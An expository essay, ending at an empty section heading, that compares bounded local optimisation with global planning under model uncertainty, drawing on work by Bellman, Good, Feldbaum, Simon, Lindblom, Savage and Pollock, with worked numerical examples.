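# Bounded local optimisation versus global planning under model uncertainty

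## What it means to optimise locally or plan globally

Bounded local optimisation and global planning are two ways for an agent, which may be a person, firm, government or machine, to choose what to do when its model of the world may be wrong. In global planning, the agent compares all the plans open to it over the whole period that matters and picks the best. In bounded local optimisation, it picks the best of only those options close enough to its present situation that it has some reason to believe its forecasts. Decision theorists, control engineers, economists and political philosophers have all argued over this choice, but mostly in separate literatures that use the same words differently, so this section starts by defining the terms.

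### Models and how they go wrong

A *model* is the agent's representation of what follows from each action, such as a commuter's belief that the bus takes twenty minutes to reach the station. The agent's *nominal model* is the single best-estimate model from which it first computes a plan. A commuter who leaves home exactly twenty minutes before the train acts as if the nominal model were true.

*Model uncertainty* means not knowing how far, or in what way, the model departs from the truth. The commuter may have a parameter wrong. If the trip takes twenty-five minutes, a few more mornings on the bus will correct the figure. The structure may also be wrong, for example if the trip takes fifteen minutes in the school holidays and thirty in term, but the commuter's model allows only one number. More mornings on the bus will then improve the estimate of the average, but no single number will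 be right for both periods. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues similarly that no set of parameter values will perfect a scientific model whose structure is wrong. *Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making* (2022) treats uncertainty about a model's structure as much more severe than uncertainty about its parameters, and regards a decision theory that allows only for unknown parameters as resting on very restrictive assumptions.

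Economists often divide uncertainty into three layers, which Berger, Bosetti and Liu call risk, model ambiguity and model misspecification. Risk is the randomness that remains even when the agent has the right model, such as the scatter in bus times. Ambiguity is doubt about which of several models to use, as when the commuter has two timetables and does not know which is in force. Misspecification means that none of the models the agent considers is exactly true. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the normal condition, since every model simplifies. Its example is a policy maker who must set climate policy with several climate models and fears that none of them is correct. The paper quotes the statistician George Box, who thought it "inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad", meaning that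 large errors in a model deserve more attention than small ones. A false model can still be good enough for some decisions, and the agent needs to know which ones.

### Where a model is good enough

The *region of reliability* is the set of actions, states or times for which the model's errors are small enough to act on. A cook who has always made a stew for six can trust the recipe for eight but not for two hundred. For weather forecasts, the region is a span of time. Thompson and Smith (2019) observe in *Escape from model-land* that nobody would use a detailed forecast for this day next year, although a computer could extend the simulation that far. They report that heatwaves in Pakistan can be forecast with reasonable confidence several days ahead, which gives aid agencies time to act.

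The boundary can be surprisingly close. Frigg and colleagues imagine a pond of fast-breeding fish, where $r$ is the density of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that each week's density follows from the last by the rule

$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t).$$

The true rule gives this expression a weight of 90% and a slightly different formula the other 10%. After one week, the true rule and the forecaster's never differ by more than 0.005, or half a percent of the pond's capacity. Both rules were run forward from 1,024 starting densities, all consistent with one true starting point. The two spreads of predicted densities overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four. After eight weeks they barely overlapped, and the forecaster rated as very likely outcomes that did not happen.

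Researchers dispute how far this generalises. Frigg and colleagues argue that the slightest structural error can ruin a nonlinear model's probability forecasts, which they call the hawkmoth effect. The philosopher Eric Winsberg and co-authors have rejected their argument in at least four publications, and Frigg and Smith reply in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) that the criticisms fail. The pond example alone shows that excellent accuracy one step ahead does not guarantee any accuracy eight steps ahead.

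Agents rarely know exactly where the boundary lies. For tomorrow's weather, they can find it by checking many forecasts against what happened. Thompson and Smith contrast this with "climate-like" tasks, where the outcome arrives too late to help and people must rely on judgement. In one international climate assessment, for example, experts judged that the global average temperature in 2100 had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within the models' 90% range.

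### Landscapes, optima and horizons

A *landscape* is a set of options together with a notion of nearness and a value for each option. In a landscape of soup recipes, for example, two recipes are near each other if they differ by a pinch of something, and a recipe's value is how good the soup tastes. A *local optimum* is an option better than all its neighbours, such as a soup that no pinch of anything would improve, even if a quite different soup would taste far better. The *global optimum* is the best option of all. A landscape with many local optima is *rugged*. *The Value of Moderate Obsession* describes a substantial body of theory that models organisations' decisions as a search over a rugged landscape.

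Whether an option is a local optimum depends on which other options count as near it. In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (2003), the philosopher John Pollock describes an agent that must deliver some gold and some silver by truck, where the load may damage the truck if it carries both together. Delivering both on one trip is better than delivering only the gold, and making two separate trips is better still. An agent that may only swap one plan for one other plan will stay with the single trip, since every such swap makes things worse. If it may drop one plan and add two in the same move, it will find the better option of two trips.

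The *horizon* is how many steps ahead the agent looks when it evaluates a plan. A household that budgets to retirement has a longer horizon than one that budgets to the end of the month.

With these terms, global planning has an exact definition. For each plan $A$, multiply the value $U(O)$ of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if the agent carries out the plan, and add up the results:

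$$EV(A) = \sum_O U(O)\,P(O \mid A).$$

A plan is optimal if no alternative has a higher expected value. Pollock rejects this standard for agents in the real world. A plan that covered every situation describable by just 300 yes-or-no properties would have to provide for about $10^{90}$ situations, twelve orders of magnitude more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. Pollock would instead have agents keep one master plan for all their goals and revise it piece by piece. The changes are usually small, but agents judge them globally, accepting any that raises the expected value of the whole plan.

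### Three meanings of "local"

Pollock's proposal is awkward to classify because "local" has at least three meanings in these debates.

Optimisation can be local in three senses. First, it can consider only small changes from the present situation. According to the summary of the political scientist Charles Lindblom's view in Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, administrators usually consider only policies that differ slightly from those already in effect. Second, it can look only a short time ahead. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, separate this from the first sense when they describe how organisations that learn from experience come to overlook both "distant times" and "distant places". Third, it can rely only on what one person or unit knows. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives the example of a shipper who makes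 a living from the empty or half-filled journeys of tramp steamers, using facts about time and place that no central office has.

The size of a change, how far ahead the decision-maker looks, and how much of the system they have information about can vary independently. A worker who puts slightly more into a pension each month makes a small change with a thirty-year horizon, while a gambler who bets the house on the next race makes a large change with a horizon of five minutes. Hayek's shipper, who acts on local knowledge, may sign a ten-year lease on a new fleet, while a finance ministry with statistics on the whole economy may move one tax rate by half a point.

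An argument for one kind of locality therefore need not support the others. The fish pond gives a reason to distrust distant forecasts, but no reason to avoid a drastic step whose results will all be in by next week. Hayek's argument concerns who should decide, and Hayek says outright that the quarrel over economic planning is not about whether to plan. The people on the spot may plan as boldly and as far ahead as they like. (Hayek also thinks they cannot decide on local facts alone, and need prices to tell them how scarce things are elsewhere.)

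Much of the confusion comes from traditions that recommend several of these things together. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, separates Lindblom's approach into local search, iterative adaptation and the distributed intelligence of many minds. He finds that all three are flourishing in fields such as computer science, although their original combination is no longer a clearly identifiable way of making policy. Iterative adaptation means acting, looking at the result and adjusting. It is easy to confuse with having a short horizon, but a navigator who corrects course every hour may still have planned the whole voyage.

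### One move, worked through

Suppose a café owner is choosing a number of extra hours to stay open each week, $d$, from zero to ten. Experience with hours close to the current ones suggests that each extra hour brings 4 units of profit, so the nominal model predicts a gain of $4d$. But the owner has never stayed open late and knows the forecast may overstate the gain by up to $0.5d^2$.

The square arises because the owner is extending a straight line from the present situation, while the true relation is probably a curve. When a straight line approximates a smooth curve that it touches at one point, the largest possible error is tiny near that point and grows with the square of the distance from it, at a rate set by how sharply the curve can bend.

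Subtracting the largest overstatement from the prediction leaves the gain that the owner can count on:

$$G(d) = 4d - 0.5d^2.$$

| Extra hours ($d$) | Predicted gain | Largest overstatement | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 8 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | −10 |

The slope of $G$ is $4 - d$, so the guaranteed gain rises until four hours, then falls, reaching zero at eight. At ten hours, the model alone predicts a gain of 40, but the owner could lose 10. An owner who wants the best guaranteed result therefore stays open four more hours. This is a bounded local choice, and the bound comes entirely from the possible error, since under the nominal model the longest available extension is best.

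Now suppose the forecast is as likely to be too low as too high, so that the errors average zero at every $d$. The average gain is then $4d$, so ten hours is the better choice, with an average gain of 40 compared with 16 for four hours. The loss of 10 is still possible, but so is a gain of 90 if the errors can be equally large in the other direction. The owner has a reason to choose fewer hours only if a loss of 10 would be ruinous or if they weigh losses much more heavily than gains.

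In an intermediate case, the overstatement is equally likely to be anything from zero to $0.5d^2$. It then averages $0.25d^2$, so the average gain is $4d - 0.25d^2$, which peaks at 16 with eight hours. An owner who cares only about averages will therefore also stop short of ten hours when the errors tend to be overstatements, though well beyond the cautious owner's four.

How the error grows also matters. If the forecast could be too high by at most $d$, the guaranteed gain would be $3d$, and even the most cautious owner would choose ten hours. If it could be too high by $5d$, every extension would risk a loss, and the same owner would change nothing. Such an owner would choose a moderate step only if the possible error starts small and then outgrows the gain. The choice between local optimisation and global planning therefore depends on what the agent knows about how large its model's errors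 can get, how fast they grow, and whether they tend to go in one direction.

### The positions and what divides them

Advocates of global planning would include uncertainty in the plan as probabilities and still choose the plan with the highest expected value. Theorists of bounded rationality answer that no real agent can search all plans, so it should stop searching when it finds an option that meets a set standard, which they call *satisficing*, or improve matters in small steps. The robust control approach is to choose what performs acceptably across a set of models around the nominal one, and Hansen and Sargent bring this approach into statistical decision theory in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*. Critics of central planning argue that the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people, so no single planner could build an adequate model. An intermediate approach is to plan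 far ahead, commit only to the next step, and plan again after seeing the result.

Four questions divide these views, and each has proofs, simulations or experiments that bear on it:

- Can an agent tell where its model is reliable, as trust-region algorithms try to do by widening or narrowing the range of allowed moves as predictions succeed or fail?
- Does a wider search select plans for their errors, so that the option with the highest estimate tends to fall short of it (the *optimizer's curse*) even when the errors average zero across all the options?
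- How often does step-by-step improvement stop at a local optimum well below the best?
- How far ahead is it worth planning with a model that the agent has had to learn from limited data?

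## The case for planning globally with the uncertainty inside the plan

The case for global planning starts from a simple fact: the best option in a set is never worse than the best option in part of that set. If $A$ contains every plan open to the agent, and $S$ contains only the plans close to its present situation, then

$$\max_{a \in A} EV(a) \ge \max_{a \in S} EV(a).$$

An agent with sound beliefs and unlimited computation therefore cannot gain by restricting its options. At best, the restriction makes no difference, when the option the agent would have chosen is still available.

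Planning globally still requires the agent to account for the model's errors. The café owner who cared only about averages stopped at eight extra hours when the forecast tended to be too high. A rule of never adding more than four hours would have cut the average gain from 16 to 12. For a global planner, a limit on step size is at best a substitute for a calculation it could do directly.

### Working backwards from the end

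An agent could find the best plan by comparing every possible sequence of decisions, but twenty yes-or-no decisions already make more than a million sequences. Richard Bellman found a shorter way. His principle of optimality, stated in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954), is that whatever the first decision in an optimal plan is, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the situation it leads to. An agent can therefore solve the last step first and work backwards, a method known as backward induction.

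Suppose a farmer leases a field for two years and can sow wheat or clover each year. Clover earns little, but wheat grows far better after it.

| First year (profit) | Second year (profit) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat (5) | Wheat (2) | 7 |
| Wheat (5) | Clover (1) | 6 |
| Clover (1) | Wheat (9) | 10 |
| Clover (1) | Clover (1) | 2 |

A greedy farmer, who picks whatever earns most this year, sows wheat and can earn at most 7 in total. A farmer who works backwards starts with the second year, which can earn at most 2 after wheat and 9 after clover. Adding the first year's profits gives totals of 7 and 10, so this farmer sows clover.

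In Bellman's notation, $p$ is the state of the system (here the condition of the soil and the money earned so far), $T_k(p)$ is the state that decision $k$ leads to, and $f_N(p)$ is the best result the agent can reach in $N$ steps:

$$f_N(p) = \max_k f_{N-1}(T_k(p)).$$

When outcomes are random, the agent averages over the possible next states. If the system can be in only 50 states at each stage, the twenty decisions take 20 × 50 × 2 = 2,000 evaluations instead of a million. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, so the agent has an action to take even if it reaches an unlikely state.

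A greedy rule, which looks only at the next step, is sometimes optimal. Bellman describes an owner with two gold mines and one fragile machine, which may break for good each time the owner uses it. The best policy is to choose the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. But Bellman adds that others had found a counterexample to this kind of rule in a more complicated problem, so an agent that relies on one needs some reason to think it works for its own problem.

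### Doubt about the model, and free information

So far the farmer has known how clover affects the soil. A planner who does not know gives each possible model a probability and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, which raises those of the models that predicted the evidence best. Suppose the farmer thinks there is an even chance that clover does nothing for this soil, in which case wheat sown after it earns only 2. Sowing clover first is then worth either 10 or 3, an average of 6.5, while sowing wheat first is worth 7, so the farmer sows wheat first.

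Now a neighbour offers a free and perfect soil test. Half the time it will show that clover works, and the farmer will make 10. Otherwise the farmer will sow wheat and make 7. The average is 8.5, so the test is worth 1.5 before anyone knows its result. A test that is right 80% of the time is still worth 0.8. One that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable result would raise the average return from clover only to 6.85, so the farmer would still sow wheat.

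The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for an agent of this kind. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and the logician Janina Hosiasson. Let $H_i$ be the hypotheses, $E_k$ the possible results of an experiment, and $u_{ij}$ the value of act $j$ if hypothesis $i$ is true. Define

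$$g(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

An agent that acts without the experiment must pick one act for all results, and gets $\max_j \sum_k g(j,k)$. Waiting for the result lets it pick the best act for each one, which gives $\sum_k \max_j g(j,k)$. The second amount is never smaller than the first, and it is larger unless one act is best for every result. This is the subset argument again, since the plans open to an agent that waits include doing the same thing after every result.

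In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms points out that the proof assumes the experiment does not disturb what it measures. He recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match from getting wet and lights it to make sure it is dry. He also notes that the proof assumes the agent is certain it will update correctly and then choose well.

The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, where an agent values an act by what the act is evidence for. In Skyrms's example, a predictor puts \$1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible \$1,000. An evidential agent will refuse a free look inside the closed box, because it expects that after looking it would take all the money whatever it saw, and taking everything is evidence that the box is empty.

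### Actions chosen partly for what they reveal

The farmer's soil test was free, but an agent usually has to act to learn. Suppose the farmer will lease a second field with the same kind of soil once the first lease ends. Sowing wheat first in both fields earns 14. Sowing clover first in the first field earns 6.5 on average and also shows whether clover works, which makes the second field worth 8.5. The total is 15, so the farmer should now start with clover, even though it is the worse choice for the first field alone.

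Control engineers call this dual control, a term the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). A controller must both bring a system to the desired state and learn how the system responds. *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) describes combining trial actions "of a cognitive nature" with actions that direct the system towards its goal.

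Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain the problem with a system that has one variable:

$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + b u_k + \xi_k.$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the target, $u$ is the controller's push, and $\xi$ is noise. The value of $a$ is known but $b$, the effect of a push, is not. The controller's belief about $b$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Its loss is the square of the remaining distance plus $U$ times the square of the push.

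A controller that treats its best estimate as the truth sets

$$u = -\frac{a\mu x}{U + \mu^2}.$$

A cautious controller minimises the expected cost of the next step, which adds the variance to the denominator:

$$u = -\frac{a\mu x}{U + \sigma^2 + \mu^2}.$$

Suppose that $a$, $x$, $\mu$, $U$ and the variance of the noise all equal 1, and that $\sigma^2$ is 98, so the estimate of $b$ is very uncertain. The controller that treats its estimate as exact pushes with a force of 0.5. Its expected cost for that step, leaving out the noise, is 25, since the push may send the system far off target. But the result of the push reduces the variance of the estimate from 98 to about 4. The cautious controller pushes with a force of 0.01 and has an expected cost of just under 1, but its variance only falls to 97. The high variance keeps the push small, and so small a push provides too little information to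 reduce the variance much. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon.

A dual controller avoids both problems by working backwards over beliefs. The state includes the controller's estimate and variance as well as its position. For each possible first push, the controller calculates what it might observe, how its belief would change and how well it could then act. It chooses the push with the lowest total expected cost. The cautious rule is still right for the last step, because there is no later step where new information could help.

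The benefit of planning with the uncertainty inside the plan varies a good deal. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, compared five controllers on seven versions of a two-step problem, with 10,000 simulated runs for each. In one version, it was uncertain whether a push would move the system up or down. Four of the controllers did nothing at the first step, and their average loss was 24.10. An approximate dual controller probed the system and reduced the loss to 18.70, close to the optimum of 17.60. In the other six versions, the same dual controller did worse than a merely cautious one, which came within 5% of the optimum every time. Bar-Shalom and Tse think the short horizon helped the cautious controller, and in these six versions it also learned something about the system by accident through ordinary control.

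Even without deliberate probing, planning with the uncertainty included can do much better than trusting the nominal model. Schneider, in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, simulated a cart that had to carry an upright pole to a target without dropping it. The data came from a small region near the target. When the cart started 17 units away, a planner that assumed the learned model was correct dropped the pole. A planner that used the same 50 data points but averaged over the model's possible errors reached the target on its first trial, moving very conservatively, at a cost of 12,393. It moved faster as new data came in, and by the third trial the cost was 6,270. This planner stayed near familiar states without an explicit rule to do so, because its plan counted the chance of dropping the pole, which carried a penalty of a million.

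### When no single step helps

Another argument for global planning concerns options that are worthwhile only in combination. Suppose two sectors of an economy can each build factories. A sector that invests alone loses 2 because it has too few customers. If both invest, each gains 2, since each sector's workers buy the other's goods.

| | The other sector invests | The other sector does not |
|---|---|---|
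| **This sector invests** | +2 | −2 |
| **This sector does not** | 0 | 0 |

If neither sector has invested, investment by one alone doesn't improve matters, but investment by both brings a total gain of 4. The idea goes back to the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan's article *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe* (1943), which dealt with poor regions of Europe and started a line of work on what economists call the "big push".

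The conditions for a big push are stricter than they look. *Industrialization and the Big Push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) begins with a model in which factories help one another only by making profits that their owners spend. National income is labour income plus profits. Suppose labour income is 10, a factory costs 6, and each industrialised sector earns a margin equal to half of national income. When national income is 10, a small sector that invests alone loses 1, because its margin of 5 does not cover the cost. If every sector invests, national income falls to 8 and each sector loses 2. Each firm's loss lowers national income and therefore other firms' margins, so in this model investing together cannot rescue projects that fail alone.

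A big push works only if a factory can help other firms even while it loses money. Murphy and colleagues model three ways this can happen. The factory may pay higher wages, which its workers spend on other firms' goods. It may cut future costs and so raise spending later, when other new factories need customers. Or it may share the fixed cost of a railway. They acknowledge that free trade would weaken the argument based on small home markets, but they cite research attributing over 70% of industrial growth in countries of more than 20 million people to growing domestic demand. They also urge caution about drawing policies from such simplified models.

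The example is a particular problem for an agent that relies on small experiments. Suppose a government is unsure whether the two sectors help each other or would each lose 2 regardless of the other. A trial in one sector will lose 2 either way, so the government learns nothing from it about the joint move. If the government thinks it more likely than not that the sectors help each other, the joint move has a positive expected value and is also the only informative test. However, the example only shows that an agent should consider some joint moves, not that it must search every combination, of which thirty sectors would have about a billion. In Pollock's truck example, it was enough to drop one plan and add two.

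### What the case assumes, and the planner's replies

The case for global planning assumes that the truth lies among the models the agent considers. Planners usually reply by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", and giving it some probability. Suppose the farmer sows clover and then earns 15 from wheat, when the two models allowed only 9 or 2. Nearly all the probability moves to the catch-all, and the farmer knows that both models were wrong. But "something else" does not predict what any crop will earn next year, so the farmer cannot calculate the expected value of sowing one until somebody thinks of a new model. An agent can therefore use a catch-all to recognise when to stop trusting its models, but not to decide how to act in the meantime. The warning may also come too late if the plan has already done irreversible damage.

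A planner could instead consider every environment that a computer could simulate. The true environment is then much more likely to be among them, but *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) cites a proof that no agent eventually acts optimally in all of them under standard discounting of future rewards.

The argument also assumes that the agent starts with sensible probabilities, called its prior. Planners can use a hierarchical prior, which treats the prior's own settings as unknown. The farmer might be unsure what share of fields in the district respond to clover, and could estimate it from the neighbours' harvests. This works well when there are many similar cases, and the more there are, the less the choices at the top of the hierarchy matter. For a decision unlike any other, the planner still has to guess, but about the prior's settings instead of the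 prior itself.

Planners can add that evidence will correct a poor prior that does not rule out the truth, but the theorems supporting this cover only forecasts of what happens under the policy the agent actually follows. Suppose the farmer gives clover only a 5% chance of working, expects to lease one field after another, and values each lease at 90% of the one before. A trial of clover costs 3.65 on average and has an expected benefit of only 1.35 on later fields, so the farmer always sows wheat and never learns whether clover would have earned 3 more per field. More generally, Sunehag and Hutter note that such an agent can fail to become optimal even when it has finitely many models and gives each a positive probability.

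They propose an agent that acts on the most favourable model not yet refuted. It would try clover straight away, losing 4 if clover fails. They prove that the agent eventually acts optimally whenever the true model is one of a finite set of deterministic models. A defender of expected value would answer that the first farmer was right to sow wheat if clover works in only 5% of such districts. That is fair, but the quality of the plan then depends on the quality of the prior.

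Finally, the agent must be able to carry out the computation. Even Savage, whose decision theory Good used, meant it only for limited problems. In *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) study a system with one fixed unknown number, where two numbers describe the agent's whole belief. Even there, backward induction generally gives no formula for the optimal cost.

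Advocates of global planning reply that an agent can approximate the optimal plan. In the 1970s, Bar-Shalom and Tse's method could handle a 20-step problem with six unknown parameters in about 45 seconds on a Univac computer. In *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) prove that an optimal policy exists for a simplified version of the problem, and that standard algorithms converge to the optimal cost if their errors shrink to zero. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derives an explicit solution for single-input systems by optimising for the worst case instead of the average. The resulting controller adds random pushes while data are scarce and later acts on its best estimate.

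These results make dual control usable for some well-defined systems. But the subset argument applies to the true expected values of plans, and an agent that approximates has only estimates of them. If the agent overrates a distant plan, a wider search can leave it worse off than a narrow one.

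## The case from limited reasoning: satisficing and step-by-step policy

Leonard Savage did as much as anyone to establish expected value as the standard for rational choice, but did not think people could apply it to everything at once. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) contrasts "Look before you leap", which means settling on a plan for every contingency before starting, with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", which means leaving later decisions until later. Savage's theory formalises the first proverb. Taken to its extreme, however, that proverb would require people to choose a detailed policy now for the rest of their lives. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous", and nobody could plan even a picnic that way.

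Savage therefore restricted the theory to *small worlds*, problems narrow enough for the agent to list every act, state and consequence. In one example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. With three acts and two states, there are only six consequences to compare. If the cook isn't sure that one bad egg spoils an omelette, there are four states instead of two. Savage could not give criteria for choosing a small world, and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience. This is a serious gap, because an agent that leaves out something important will optimise for the wrong problem.

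The economist Ken Binmore bases his critique of modern decision theory on this restriction. In *Rational Decisions*, he holds that Bayesian theory does not suit the large worlds of scientific discovery and macroeconomics. His *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) explains why. Savage's axioms require an agent's choices to be consistent with one another, but do not require its beliefs to be accurate. To get beliefs worth acting on, the agent has to imagine each piece of news it might receive, ask what it would then believe, and revise its gut feelings until all the answers fit together. It can finish this only in a small world. In a large one, an event such as the credit crunch of 2007–2008 may have implications the agent never worked out, which gives it good reason to think again instead of updating mechanically. Binmore still considers Bayesian theory as good a modelling tool as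 any available, and objects only to treating it as the one rational method for every decision.

### How fast the numbers grow

Suppose a town council describes its housing market with ten variables, each with ten possible levels. The market has ten billion possible states. Backward induction has to evaluate every state at each step, which a fast computer can do. With twenty variables there are $10^{20}$ states, and a computer that evaluated a billion states per second would need about 3,000 years for a single step.

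However, people can sometimes find the best plan easily even when a problem has a huge number of states. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock describes a table with 300 blocks and a button for each one. Pushing a button costs \$2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block, which pays \$100 if it works. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy block only one time in ten. The player has 300 chances to push a button and can pay \$1 between pushes to look at the table. This problem has about $10^{180}$ states, and Pollock found that none of the decision-theoretic planners available at the time could solve it. People see almost at once that the best plan is to push each button once and never look. The first push at a block earns \$53 on average, while a second push at a block that did not move earns only \$8.

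People manage this because the blocks are all alike and a sensible plan never reaches most of the states. The argument from scale therefore applies to problems without such a simple structure, or to agents that cannot recognise it.

### Searching until something is good enough

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed a different standard for agents that cannot examine all their options. In his paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the agent sets an *aspiration level*, the least it will regard as satisfactory, and takes the first option that reaches it. The level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find. It falls when they are hard to find, which helps to ensure that the search ends.

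Simon's main example is the sale of a house. Suppose a seller has three days and receives one offer a day, which is equally likely to be \$12,000, \$15,000 or \$18,000. A seller who refuses the first two offers must accept the third. The seller can find the best rule by working backwards. The third offer averages \$15,000, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower. Reaching the second day is therefore worth \$16,000 on average, so on the first day the seller should accept only \$18,000. This rule gives an average sale price of \$16,667.

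A seller who takes the first offer of at least \$15,000 gets \$16,333 on average, only 2% less than the optimum. One who holds out for \$20,000 always ends up with the last offer, which averages \$15,000. Satisficing can therefore come close to the optimum, but only with a sensible aspiration level. Simon derives the best acceptance price for the general case and points out that the seller needs almost complete information about future offers to calculate it. A seller without that information can start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come in.

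Agents need a simpler rule than optimisation, such as satisficing, because they generally do not know how much time and effort further searching will take or what they will gain from it. An economist might object that satisficing is just optimisation that takes this time and effort into account, so the agent should search until another look is likely to take more than it is worth. Simon accepts that an agent could calculate how persistent to be if it knew all of these quantities.

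Satisficing can greatly reduce the amount of search. In the middle of a chess game, sixteen moves (eight by each player) can unfold in about $10^{24}$ ways. Simon tried looking for a move that led to a clearly won position, dropping it if any of the opponent's replies refuted it. In two test positions, this took fewer than 100 lines of play. The method depends on the player's ability to recognise a won position.

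A year later, Simon asked how much foresight an animal needs to survive. The animal wanders along branching paths, with food at a share $p$ of the junctions. Each junction leads to $d$ others. The animal can see $v$ moves ahead and can make $H$ moves between meals. It wanders at random until it sees food and then goes straight to it. Since each move brings $d^v$ new junctions into view, the probability that it starves before its next meal is

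$$(1-p)^{(H-v)d^v}.$$

Suppose an animal can make 100 moves without eating, ten paths lead on from each junction, and one junction in 10,000 has food. The animal starves 38% of the time if it can see two moves ahead, but only about six times in 100,000 if it can see three. Seeing one more move ahead nearly eliminates the risk of starvation, without the animal needing a map or having to calculate expected value.

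This result depends on an environment with food scattered at random and no dead ends. Simon's discussion of an ant on a beach, in *The Psychology of Thinking*, shows the weakness of short horizons. The ant knows roughly where home is and deals with obstacles as it reaches them, so they can easily trap it into long detours.

### Root and branch

Charles Lindblom applied similar ideas to government in *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), which describes two ways an administrator could set policy on inflation. Lindblom calls them the root method and the branch method. With the root method, the administrator lists every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and works out how much of one is worth how much of another. The administrator then compares all possible policies, including abolishing markets and removing all public controls.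 With the branch method, the administrator aims to keep prices level, considers one or two other goals and sets most other values aside for the moment.

Course notes in the University of Utah's *Muddling Through* set out the contrast in five pairs:

| | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| **Values** | Usually settle them before comparing policies | Choose values and policies together |
| **Means and ends** | Fix the ends, then look for means | Do not separate the two |
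| **Sign of a good policy** | It is the best means to the chosen ends | Analysts agree on it, even if they disagree about its purpose |
| **Analysis** | Cover every important factor | Leave out some important outcomes, policies and values |
| **Theory** | Often rely on it heavily | Compare one policy with the next, with little or no theory |

According to *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom defended leaving out important values by arguing that every important interest has a "watchdog". If the finance ministry forgets about small savers, somebody else will speak up for them, and bargaining among these parties may take account of more values than any one analyst could. This is plausible for organised interests such as trade unions, but much less so for people who have no organisation or are not yet born.

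The branch method can also make sound decisions look arbitrary. Officials who have followed a policy through many small changes know things about it that outsiders do not. Travelwest's *Incrementalism or muddling through* (2020) notes that officials and outsiders may therefore find each other unsatisfactory, even when both seem to be talking intelligently.

In the 1940s, the philosopher Karl Popper had already given another reason for small reforms: they let a government trace its mistakes. If it changes the schools, the tax system and land ownership in the same year, and incomes then fall, it cannot tell which reform was responsible. If it makes one change at a time, it can compare the result with what it expected and correct the error. Popper also thought that people carrying out a sweeping plan would be tempted to silence complaints, and so would lose the reports that could show them what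 was going wrong.

Popper's point about causes concerns how many changes a government makes at once more than how large they are. A government can often trace the effects of one drastic change, but not those of twenty tiny changes made together. If it has many towns, though, it could separate the effects of simultaneous reforms by assigning different combinations to towns at random. Small trials are also not always informative, as in the example of the two industrial sectors.

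### Plans with no best one among them

Pollock objects to requiring optimal plans on grounds that would hold even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Suppose an office robot needs to deliver a document to only one of two offices. Delivery to office 1 is worth 10 and delivery to office 2 is worth 8, so office 1 looks better. But recharging the battery is worth 5, so the plan "deliver to office 2, then recharge" has an expected value of 13, which is higher than that of the competing plan to deliver to office 1. The plan "deliver to office 1, then recharge" is better still, at 15, but a plan that adds some other useful errand will be better than that. If the robot can adopt a plan only when no competing plan is better, it may never adopt one.

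Pollock rejects the natural response of banning plans that add unrelated errands, because agents sometimes need such combinations. In the truck example, the best plan joins two separate goals, delivering the gold and delivering the silver. Another response is to compare only plans that cover the rest of the agent's existence, since nobody can extend those, but such plans would have to provide for $10^{90}$ situations.

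Pollock calls the alternative *locally global planning*. The agent keeps revising its master plan, accepting any change that raises the expected value of the whole. It starts with no plans, so it can provisionally accept any plan that is better than doing nothing. When it has to act, it follows the best plan it has found so far.

This differs from satisficing with a fixed standard. If the standard is 12, a satisficing robot rejects the first delivery plan, worth 10, then accepts the plan worth 13 and keeps it even after learning of the one worth 15. Pollock's robot would take the plan worth 10 if it had nothing better, then switch to 13 and 15 as it thought of them. The difference is smaller with Simon's version, since a rising aspiration level can also lead an agent to look for better options.

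Building a master plan piece by piece works only if the pieces mostly don't interfere with each other. Pollock assumes that two plans together are ordinarily worth the sum of their separate values, and that the agent can spot the exceptions and often repair them. The two industrial sectors are an exception, since each investment loses money alone. An agent following Pollock's rule would adopt the joint investment if it thought of it, but the rule includes no method for finding such combinations, and Pollock offers only tentative suggestions for how to search.

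### Optimising the program instead of the plan

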